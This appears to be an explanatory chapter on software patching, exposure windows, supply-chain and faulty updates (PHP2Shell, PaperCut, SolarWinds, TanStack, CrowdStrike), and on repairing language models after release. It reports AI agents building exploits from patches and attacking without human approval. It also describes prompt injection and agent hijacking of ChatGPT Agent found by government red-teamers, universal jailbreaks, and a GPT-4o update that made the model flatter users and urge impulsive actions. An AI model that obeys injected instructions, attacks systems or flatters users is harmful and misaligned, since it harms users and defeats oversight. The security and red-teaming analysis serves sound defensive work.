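PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers patched two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the first. When PHP runs out of memory, it jumps straight to its shutdown routine, even if it is halfway through building a piece of data. The shutdown routine treats the half-built data as complete, which lets an attacker run commands on the server by sending the right web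 request.

PHP2Shell went through six stages:

1. Discovery: the maintainers had known about the memory problem since 2024, but it looked too complex to exploit. In August 2026, researchers at the company Calif built working exploits with the help of AI models.
2. Report: Calif told the maintainers the same month. The companies Wiz and OpenAI later found the flaws independently.
3. Writing the patch: earlier work on the memory problem had "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). A fix could have broken other people's extensions to PHP, and the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.
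4. Publishing the patch: details leaked on 20 October, so the maintainers released the patch on 21 October, a day early.
5. Exploitation: Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quotes an analyst at Symantec who said the first reported attempts came 19 minutes after the flaws became public. Amazon had already seen an attempt on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) notes that Amazon does not know whether it would have worked on a real system.
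6. Installing the patch: on a supported version this took a small update and a restart. But the official releases covered only PHP 8.2 and newer, and Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* (2026) reports that over a third of PHP sites ran something older. The maintainers published source code fixes for some of the older versions and none for the oldest.

The exposure window opens when an attacker has a working exploit and closes when the owner installs the patch. If Amazon's early visitor had a working exploit, PHP2Shell was a zero-day and the window opened before owners had a patch to install.

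The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions soon after. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution. Yet three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) found only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet.

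The exploit was hard to use because the attacker had to know how a particular build of PHP arranged its memory, which is difficult to find out remotely without crashing the program. Suppliers compile PHP in different ways, so servers running nominally the same software differed. The Air Force workshop recommended creating such differences deliberately, but these arose naturally. Attackers did run code on decoy servers, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, but the owners had deliberately made those servers easy targets.

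The number of known break-ins will probably rise, since victims often discover them weeks or months later. An attacker could also use PHP2Shell to read passwords and access keys from a server's memory without taking control of the server. Installing the patch does not disable keys that have already been copied.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

Suppose a program copies each incoming message into a space of 512 bytes without checking its length. A patch adds a line that rejects longer messages. Anyone who compares the two versions will see the new line and can infer that a message of 513 bytes does something dangerous in the old one. Even if the maker keeps the source code secret, attackers can compare the compiled programs.

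*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that automated the next step, creating the exploit. The system located a check that the patch had added, then wrote a formula describing every input that would reach the check and fail it. A solver searched for an input that satisfied the formula. The system produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, often within minutes, although some only crashed the program. It worked best on patches that add a simple check, but many flaws require a more complicated repair.

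AI models can analyze messier changes. In May 2026 the makers of Drupal, a program for managing websites, announced an upcoming critical patch. Miggo Security set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to monitor the public code. Itai Goldman, one of the company's founders, writes in SC Media that the team had a working exploit 51 minutes after the patch came out. The agent got stuck once and a researcher had to help. Goldman estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days. This was a single test by a security company that knew the patch was coming, but attackers can read advance announcements too.

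Reading a patch quickly also helps defenders. When Drupal issued an earlier critical patch, Cloudflare (2019) identified the type of flaw within 15 minutes and blocked the exploit for its customers well before it saw real attacks.

An attacker used the same method on PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices. PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August 2026. According to GreyNoise (2026), a security company that tracked the attacker's server, the attacker downloaded the old and new versions on 31 August and had AI agents compare them and develop exploits, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker broke into the first real victim just under four hours after starting. The next day, hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign reached at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

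GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the others. In at least one case, a firewall stopped the attack. The attacker started four days after the advisory, so anyone who had patched by then was safe, however fast the agents worked.

Google has since found a server holding stolen data and a system called exploit_agent. The system's operators had configured it to compare code from before and after patches and to attack without human approval. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* adds that Google did not show that all of exploit_agent's exploits worked.

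Brumley and colleagues considered distributing encrypted patches and releasing the key once most machines had a copy, so that everyone could install them at the same time. This would help machines that update automatically, but it would do little for a server whose owner waits weeks to install them, or for open-source software, where the fix appears in public code.

### Slammer and WannaCry

Worms caused some of their worst damage through flaws that already had patches. The Slammer worm used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 machines, and more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Nobody could respond in that time, so only patches installed beforehand helped. Some victims didn't know they had the database software, because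 it had come as part of another product.

In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted its victims' files and demanded payment. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 14 March. A month after the patch, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit, which most specialists believe came from the US National Security Agency. The worm appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. The UK's National Audit Office (2017) found that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England, and that every infected health organisation was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. A security researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran.

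Some of these delays were reasonable. An organisation has to find every affected machine, test the patch against its own software and arrange a time to restart. A faulty patch can also shut down a working system.

### What the patching and exploitation figures measure

Organisations have become slower at patching. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, according to CyberScoop's coverage of Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. This figure covers flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11. The security company Qualys supplied over a billion repair records for the analysis (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

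Verizon also found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. This figure and the 43-day median must be based on different sets of cases, because a median of 43 days means at least half the cases ended in a repair. The median may be based on flaws on individual machines, or it may exclude unfinished repairs.

As a rough guide, suppose the share of vulnerable machines halves every 43 days after a patch comes out. After t days the share still vulnerable is

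2^(−t/43).

At that rate of patching, 94% of machines would still be vulnerable after four days, when the PaperCut attacker began, and 39% after 59 days, when WannaCry appeared. A worm with R = 10 would keep spreading until more than 90% of machines were protected.

In October 2026, the credit rating company Moody's published much longer median delays of 87 days for flaws with known exploitation and 107 days for the rest (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The data came from the company Bitsight in February 2026 and covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

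Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch existed. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The Costa Rica News (2026) reported the −7 figure as "under seven days", which wrongly suggests that defenders have most of a week to install the patch.

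A mean of −7 days doesn't describe a typical flaw either. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean is −7. Faster patching would have protected users against attacks on the second flaw, but not against the zero-day attacks on the first.

The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, has the most dramatic numbers. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports that the Clock's mean time from disclosure to exploitation fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) quotes a Clock figure of under 20 hours, but cautions that the data may be less relevant than it looks and refers readers to a post by a critic, Anthony Jones.

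The Clock counts only flaws with known exploitation, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a new flaw is to be exploited. It also makes recent years look faster than they are. A flaw disclosed in 2021 and first exploited in 2024 contributes a delay of about three years to the 2021 average, but a flaw disclosed in 2026 that attackers will first exploit in 2029 isn't in the data yet. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if attackers had not sped up. The Clock's forecast for 2027 deserves even less weight than its past figures, and press reports disagree on whether it is an hour or a minute.

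| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon: median of 43 days | Apparently when a scan detects the flaw | Full repair | Flaws in CISA's catalogue |
| Moody's: median of 87 days | Apparently at disclosure | Repair | Flaws with known exploitation, disclosed in the two years to February 2026 |
| Mandiant: mean of −7 days | Release of the patch | First exploitation | Exploited flaws |
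| Zero Day Clock: mean of about one day | Public disclosure | First publicly known exploitation | Disclosed flaws with known exploitation |

Mandiant's and Verizon's figures support the conclusion that many organisations take weeks to repair flaws that attackers can exploit within days. Subtracting Mandiant's −7 from Verizon's 43 does not show that the average machine is exposed for 50 days, because one figure is a mean and the other a median, they start at different events, and they cover different flaws. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also notes that Verizon's data ended in October 2025, which was before the AI discoveries of 2026.

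### Does patching make software safer over time?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) doubted that finding and repairing flaws makes software much safer. Suppose a program has N flaws that attackers are equally likely to find, and defenders repair k of them. The chance that an attacker's next find is one of the repaired flaws is k/N. If N is 100, repairing 50 flaws halves the chance that the attacker's next find is usable. If N is a million, repairing 50 changes almost nothing, and every published patch shows attackers how to break into machines whose owners are slow to install it. Rescorla studied public records of flaws in four operating systems and found no clear evidence that people discovered fewer flaws as the software aged.

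Ozment and Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine*. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. They traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it, which separated flaws in the original code from flaws in later additions. Reports of flaws in the original code declined, so that code became safer, but slowly. Those flaws had a median life of at least 2.6 years.

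New code can hide such progress by introducing new flaws. In July 2026, WordPress, the most popular program for running websites, patched a pair of flaws called wp2shell that let an attacker without an account take over a site. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that the vulnerable versions went back only to December 2025. Two days after the PHP2Shell patch, the PHP maintainers disclosed a related flaw in versions that already included that patch, although The Hacker News (2026) says only a narrow setup was at risk.

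AI models have since found many flaws in old code. According to a Cloud Security Alliance briefing described by Help Net Security, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. In early 2026, the company AISLE found 12 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including one from 1998.

This weakens the hopeful reading of Ozment and Schechter's result, that a fall in reports means few flaws remain. Reports may also fall because people have already found most of the flaws they can find with the tools they have. PHP2Shell fits this second explanation. A researcher at Wiz said no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one". Each more capable model may therefore uncover flaws that earlier searches missed.

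But the same discoveries weaken Rescorla's argument. He thought repairs might achieve little because an attacker was unlikely to find the same flaw as a defender. Calif, Wiz and OpenAI all found PHP2Shell within a few months, which suggests that people using similar models tend to find the same flaws. If so, a maintainer who searches with the best available model and repairs the flaws it finds removes many that attackers with a similar model would find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the Moody's study, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models in cyber ability. Maintainers therefore have roughly that long before anyone can run a comparable model without a company's restrictions.

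Maintainers may not finish the repairs in that time. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes flaw-reporting programmes, including the one run by the software project cURL, that closed because they could not keep up with the reports. Finding a flaw does little to help defenders if nobody repairs it, and owners still have to install each patch.

### Protecting machines before the patch is in place

An owner who cannot patch at once can often block the attack another way, for example by turning off the vulnerable feature, restricting who can reach it, or adding a firewall rule that rejects requests resembling the exploit. Goldman argues that organisations should treat "unpatched and mitigated" as a separate state from "unpatched and exposed". Suppose two companies each need four days to test and install a patch, but one blocks the attack within four hours. Their patching statistics would be identical,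 even though one would be exposed for 4 hours and the other for 96.

Software makers can arrange this protection in advance. Molteni, Choi and colleagues report in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities* that the WordPress team told Cloudflare about wp2shell before releasing the patch, so that the company could prepare firewall rules. For PHP2Shell, Cloudflare's rules were active about nine hours before disclosure. They must have been useful almost immediately, because the company saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement.

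Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that WordPress also forced its wp2shell patch onto sites through automatic updates. Forced updates avoid the wait for owners to install a patch, but they give the software's maker less chance to notice a bad update before it reaches everyone.

These measures are weaker than a patch. A firewall rule blocks only requests that match it, so an attacker may find a form of the attack that gets through. Cloudflare's rules also protect only traffic that passes through Cloudflare. The PHP maintainers published settings that reduce the risk from PHP2Shell but said only the update removes it. Goldman advises testing any temporary block against the known exploit and its variants, and checking that legitimate users still have access.

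General restrictions can also stop an exploit that nobody has seen yet. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's briefing, limits on outgoing connections blocked every public exploit for a 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j, which affected a huge number of programs. Someone also has to act on an alarm. In a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents carried out the later steps, detection took 19 minutes, but the response began only 19 hours later.

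CISA has moved towards judging flaws by the danger they pose on a particular machine. Its 2021 directive on exploited flaws gave US federal agencies fixed deadlines for fixing them, normally two weeks for a new flaw. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 requires agencies to decide what to fix first by considering factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw, how easily it can be exploited and how much harm would follow. Under such a rule, a flaw in a server that offers an AI model to the public would be fixed before the same flaw on a machine that only a few researchers can reach. Goldman wants agencies and companies to measure their response the same way, by recording how long attackers could use a flaw as well as how long the patch took.

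## Updates that carry malware or break machines

Automatic updates speed up patching by sparing owners the work, but they also give whoever controls the update channel a way into the whole fleet. An updater usually runs with full permissions because it has to replace other programs, and firewalls let its traffic through. Unlike a worm, which has to find a way into each machine, a malicious update needs no flaw in the machines it reaches, because they download and run it themselves.

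### Malware inside genuine updates

In 2017 attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. They put a backdoor into several of its updates and used it on 27 June to install NotPetya. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread from each infected office through the local network, using stolen passwords and the same leaked exploit as WannaCry. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

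SolarWinds signed the updates to Orion, its software for monitoring the networks of large organisations, but this did not protect customers in 2020 because attackers had broken into the company's build system. While Orion was compiling, their malware swapped in an altered source file, then restored the original. The stored source code therefore showed nothing wrong, as with Thompson's compiler, and SolarWinds signed the infected update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the malware went unnoticed for about nine months. The attackers broke further into the systems of a small share of those customers, including nine US federal agencies.

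Provenance attestations were supposed to make such attacks harder. An attestation is a signed record of where and how a piece of software was built. The build service issues it automatically, so an intruder who builds a malicious version on some other machine cannot get one that names the real project. In May 2026 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud got valid attestations anyway, by taking over the build process of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, and TanStack's own account describe an attack that worked roughly like this:

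1. The attackers copied TanStack's public code to their own account and proposed a change to it. TanStack's settings ran some of their code automatically, before anyone had reviewed it.
2. That code left malicious files in a cache, where the build service keeps files for later builds to reuse.
3. A legitimate change by the project started the real release process, which loaded the malicious files.
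4. The malicious code searched the build machine's memory for the token that proves the machine's identity to npm, the JavaScript package registry.
5. It used the token to publish infected packages directly.

The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack had not meant to release anything then, and its release process had skipped the publishing step because tests had failed. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, main branch and release process. As Kurmi points out, they confirmed which build process had produced the packages but not whether it had run as intended.

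An Endor Labs researcher quoted in The Hacker News faulted TanStack for trusting its whole repository instead of one protected branch and one release file. Narrower trust is sensible, but it probably would not have stopped this attack, because the attestations show the right branch and file.

The worm then searched for credentials that allowed publishing without a second login step, listed every package by the same maintainer, and infected those too. It reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Those packages have over 518 million cumulative downloads, but this figure doesn't show how many machines were infected.

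Repair was also risky because the malware installed a script that checked every minute whether a particular access token still worked. If the developer cancelled the token, which is normally the first thing to do after a theft, the script deleted the developer's files. Victims had to disconnect the machine and copy it before cancelling the token.

Two OpenAI employees' computers were among those infected, and the attackers took some credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone altered the company's software. OpenAI still replaced the certificates that identify its macOS apps as genuine and told users to update the apps by 12 June. The precaution makes sense because a thief with the secret key behind such a certificate could pass off malware as an OpenAI app.

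Sometimes even an update's stated origin is unreliable. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that npm recognised a trusted project by its repository's name instead of its permanent ID number. A stranger who took over an abandoned name could presumably have published as the old project. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom Security reported it.

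### The CrowdStrike failure

An update can also do serious damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those that crashed belonged to organisations that run critical services.

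CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, and the sensor regularly receives new detection rules, which compare details of an event with a list of patterns. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the pattern in the last field was a wildcard, which matches anything. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there, and so did the rules CrowdStrike had released since March.

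One of the new rules on 19 July had a real pattern in field 21. The sensor looked for a twenty-first value, read past the end of the list, and treated what it found there as a memory address, which was invalid. In an ordinary program this error would probably have crashed only that program, but in the kernel it crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking rules before release had passed the file because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

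The company already released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it classed detection rules as configuration data and did not stage them, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A customer running an older version of the sensor could therefore still receive the faulty rule. Rules are most useful while an attack is new, which is a reason to send them quickly. But this one was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so a delay of a few hours would have done little harm.

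CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but most of the crashed ones could not fetch the correction. The sensor starts early when Windows boots, so a machine would repeatedly load the bad file, crash and restart. Some recovered after several restarts. For the rest, Microsoft's *KB5042421* told users to start the machine in safe mode, find the file, delete it and restart. Many machines also needed a recovery key because their disks were encrypted. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage had made those keys inaccessible at some organisations.

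Repairing 8.5 million machines by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take over two million hours. Microsoft released a USB tool to automate part of the repair, and about 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July.

### Separate keys and independent builds

Code signing is the basic defence against a hijacked update channel. It stops an attacker who controls only the download server, but not one who has stolen the signing key or one who sends an old, validly signed update to bring back a flaw the maker has since patched.

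The Update Framework, an open design from 2010, deals with both problems by dividing the work between several sets of keys:

1. The root keys sign a list of the keys that are valid for every other job. Their owners keep them offline and can use them to replace a stolen key.
2. The targets keys sign the hash and length of each update file.
3. The snapshot key signs a list of the current version numbers, so an attacker cannot combine old and new parts.
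4. The timestamp key signs a short-lived statement of which list is the latest. If the statement expires, the machine knows that something is withholding updates from it.

A machine also stores the highest version number it has seen and rejects anything lower. The timestamp key must be on a server that is always online, so it is the easiest key to steal, but a thief who has only that key cannot make a machine install new software.

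For the important jobs, the framework can require several signatures. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one key, and the machine demands signatures from three of five. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

about a fortieth of the risk with one key. The maker can also lose two keys and still send updates. The advantage shrinks if all five keys are in the same office, or if their owners sign whatever the build system gives them.

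Because of that second weakness, The Update Framework would not have protected SolarWinds, which would have signed its altered software with the correct keys. It might have helped TanStack, because the malicious code had only the build machine's identity and could not have published anything if each release had also needed a maintainer's signature. A maintainer would have had good reason to refuse to sign, since the tests had just failed.

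Reproducible builds address a corrupted build system more directly. The maker publishes everything needed to build the software and sets up the build so that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Other people then build it on their own machines and compare hashes. If independent builders had done this with Orion, their copies would have lacked the backdoor and the hashes would have differed. But Orion's source was secret, so SolarWinds would have had to hire or appoint those builders. TanStack's code was public, and a clean rebuild would have immediately shown that the infected packages were different. Kurmi found that they contained an extra 2.3-megabyte file that the normal build would not have included, and one package had grown to 3.7 times its former size.

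Independent builds, like Wheeler's double-compiling test, don't detect malicious or faulty code in the source itself. CrowdStrike's bad rule would have passed every check described so far, because it was exactly the file the company meant to send.

### Letting other people go first

A simple defence against malicious packages is to wait before installing new versions. Some package managers, such as pnpm, can refuse any version published less than a set time ago. Reinhardt reports in *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* that an outside researcher caught the TanStack attack within 20 minutes, so a one-day rule would have blocked it. The rule also works for coding agents, which install far more packages than people can review. Adebayo cites Bloom Security's estimate that agents install close to 350 a month on some developers' machines.

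Delaying an update adds little security risk when the new version fixes no security flaw, and most new versions fix none. Security patches need an exception to the delay. That exception should depend on an independent advisory, because an attacker can describe a malicious version as an urgent patch.

If everyone waits to install an update, there may be nobody to discover a problem with it. This is less serious for malware than for ordinary faults, which often show only when people use the software. Security companies scan new packages for malware without waiting for victims to complain. StepSecurity, where Kurmi works, found the infected TanStack packages with an automated analyser.

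In a staged rollout, the maker sends the update to a small share of machines, checks that they still work, and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8.5 million machines, it would have crashed about 85,000. But each added stage makes the remaining machines wait longer, and when the update is a security patch, attackers can study it as soon as the first machines receive it. The table compares four schedules for a fleet of 8.5 million machines, assuming that the maker notices the harm as soon as it appears.

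| Schedule | Average wait per machine | Machines affected if harm appears within minutes | Machines affected if harm appears after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | None | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |
| 1% for one hour, 10% for three hours, then everyone | 3.7 hours | 85,000 | 8.5 million |
| 1% for one day, 10% for one day, then everyone | 1.9 days | 85,000 | 8.5 million |
| 1% for 15 days, then everyone | 14.9 days | 85,000 | 85,000 |

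Releasing an update in stages mainly protects against accidents. For a fault like CrowdStrike's, a rollout over hours protects as well as a rollout over days. Only the slowest rollout helps against malware that lies dormant, as the SolarWinds backdoor did for up to two weeks, and only if somebody notices when the malware becomes active.

CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them. It can also withdraw a rule between stages, but the 85,000 machines in a first stage would still need repair by hand unless they could recover automatically. Automatic rollback allows this by keeping the previous version on the machine and returning to it if the new one fails to start properly a few times. The program that triggers the rollback has to run before the updated software and be protected from changes by it.

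Rollback seems to conflict with The Update Framework's ban on old versions, since an attacker could crash a machine on purpose to restore a flawed version. Designers can reconcile the two by raising the minimum permitted version only after the new software has run successfully. Until then, the machine can return only to the previous version.

### How long to wait before installing a patch

Owners face the same choice as makers: a patch may be faulty, but an unpatched machine is open to attack. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, proposed installing a patch at the earliest time t when

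p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach.

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has noticed yet, and p_breach is the chance of a break-in if the patch isn't installed. The other terms are the expense of recovering from a faulty patch, of installing the patch, and of recovering from a break-in. The left side falls as other people try the patch, and the right side rises as exploits spread.

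To estimate p_fail, the researchers examined 136 flaws from 1999 to 2001. Patches existed for 112 of them, and the makers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the problems with these 20 became public within 17.5 days. Discoveries slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers recommended that owners who could not test patches themselves wait either 10 or 30 days before installing them.

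Their rule has a mathematical weakness. The moment when the two costs are equal is not generally the moment when their total is lowest. An owner should stop waiting when another day would add more expected loss from break-ins than it removes from faulty patches, which depends on how fast the two risks are changing. As a rough illustration, suppose the 18% risk of a faulty patch halves every 17.5 days. On the first day it falls by

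18% × ln 2 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

If a break-in does ten times as much damage as a faulty patch, waiting to install the patch is worthwhile only while the daily chance of a break-in is below 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The true threshold is probably lower, because most patch revisions don't mean that the first version crashed machines.

A server that strangers can reach may exceed this threshold as soon as a working exploit exists. In the PaperCut attacks, the first break-in came four days after the advisory, so an owner following the ten-day advice would still have been exposed. PHP2Shell was attacked even sooner, but few break-ins were confirmed. Because flaws differ so much, a fixed delay of 10 or 30 days is no longer a safe general rule. It may still suit a machine that outsiders cannot reach, such as one that controls factory equipment and cannot easily be restarted.

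Owners can still weigh the risk of a faulty patch against the risk of a break-in while they wait, and they can reduce both. Trying the patch on a few of their own machines for an hour exposes obvious crashes, and a temporary firewall rule lowers the chance of a break-in during that hour. Automatic rollback makes it much easier to recover from a faulty patch, which removes most of the reason to wait.

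## Repairing a trained model after release

CrowdStrike fixed its crashing sensor by adding a missing check to the code, but there is no similar check to add to a language model that obeys an instruction hidden in an email. The model computes every token from billions of weights, and the weights that lead it to obey the hidden instruction also help it obey its user. Researchers can change a single fact in a model, as Mithril Security did with PoisonGPT, but nobody knows how to find and correct a general tendency, such as trusting official-looking messages, in the same way.

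Developers therefore have to repair models less directly. The table compares the main methods for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The times for the system prompt and for withdrawal come from a case at OpenAI in April 2025, and the others are rough estimates.

| Repair | Time to take effect | What it reaches | Side effects and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Hours | Every conversation in that product | May change answers to unrelated requests, and an attacker may find wording that overrides it |
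| Adding an input or output filter | Hours for a simple rule, longer for a trained classifier | All traffic that passes through it | Blocks some legitimate requests and misses new kinds of attack |
| Reducing permissions | Hours or days | Every attack that needs the blocked action | The agent can do less for its user |
| Further training | Usually weeks, with testing | Everyone who uses the new version | Can change behaviour elsewhere |
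| Withdrawing the model | About a day if an earlier version is ready | Everyone who uses the developer's service | Users lose the improvements and get the earlier version's flaws back |

Developers often use a quick measure to limit the damage while they prepare a slower one. Any of these measures can fail, as two fixes for the self-copying attack on Copilot for Word did.

Changes to the software around a model may also help one model and not another. *ASEval* (2026) retested two models after an update to OpenClaw, the personal-agent program. The update isolated OpenClaw's workspace more strictly and marked tool output as untrusted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved by four percentage points on one measure. Qwen3.5-35B gained nothing and did slightly worse on two measures. The paper's explanation is that such an update helps only a model that already has some awareness of security, but two models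 are not much evidence for this.

### Joint testing with two governments

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies found flaws in the company's products and how the company fixed them. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and uses a computer for its user. CAISI found two conventional software flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker.

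The team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI did not say what it changed, but it probably fixed ordinary code, because a day is hardly enough time to retrain and test a large model. An attack that needs both a software flaw and a manipulated model fails if the developer fixes either one, and the software flaw is usually quicker to fix.

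The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI from May to August on safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. They had help that no real attacker would get, including models without some of their guardrails, the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and accounts that the company's systems would not ban. Their work produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to several kinds of fix:

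- **Engineering changes:** the testers found product settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected them.
- **Policy enforcement:** OpenAI corrected the way its systems carried out its rules on misuse, though it gave no example.
- **Classifier training:** OpenAI trained its classifiers, the models that flag harmful content, to do better at certain tasks. It also tested and improved its monitoring with universal jailbreaks from the institute, which are attacks that work for many different harmful requests.

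All these fixes changed the system around the main model. According to OpenAI, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many alarms that would probably get a real attacker banned.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the corresponding times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. Because the models are different, the comparison cannot show how much any single repair achieved. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them, and has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

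### How further training causes regressions

Training a model to resist an attack can also change behaviour that the developer meant to keep. Programmers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights θ to

θ − η g_fix,

where η is a small step size and g_fix is the direction in which the error on the repair examples rises fastest. The error on some other task then changes by roughly

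−η (g_fix · g_other),

where g_other is the corresponding direction for that task. If the two directions broadly agree, the repair improves the other task as well. If they conflict, the product in brackets is negative and the other task gets worse. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing in examples of behaviour they want to preserve, but only for behaviour they have thought of.

*CWEval* (2025) tests whether generated code both works and withstands a particular attack. One model it tested was a version of CodeLlama that researchers had trained to write more secure code. The training seemed to succeed when separate tests measured whether the code worked and whether it was secure, but the retrained model did much worse than the original when the same program had to pass both tests. It may have learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all.

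A better average can also hide regressions. Suppose a malware detector catches 950 of 1,000 samples and its updated version catches 970. The 30 samples that the new version misses may all be ones that the old version caught, so an attacker could start using them again. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls this a security regression. For a sample x with the correct label y, it occurs when

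f_old(x) = y but f_new(x) ≠ y.

The developer of a language model can check whether earlier repairs still work by saving every attack it has repaired the model against and trying them all again on each new version.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Nobody had attacked the model, but an update meant to repair a model's security could also change its behaviour in unintended ways.

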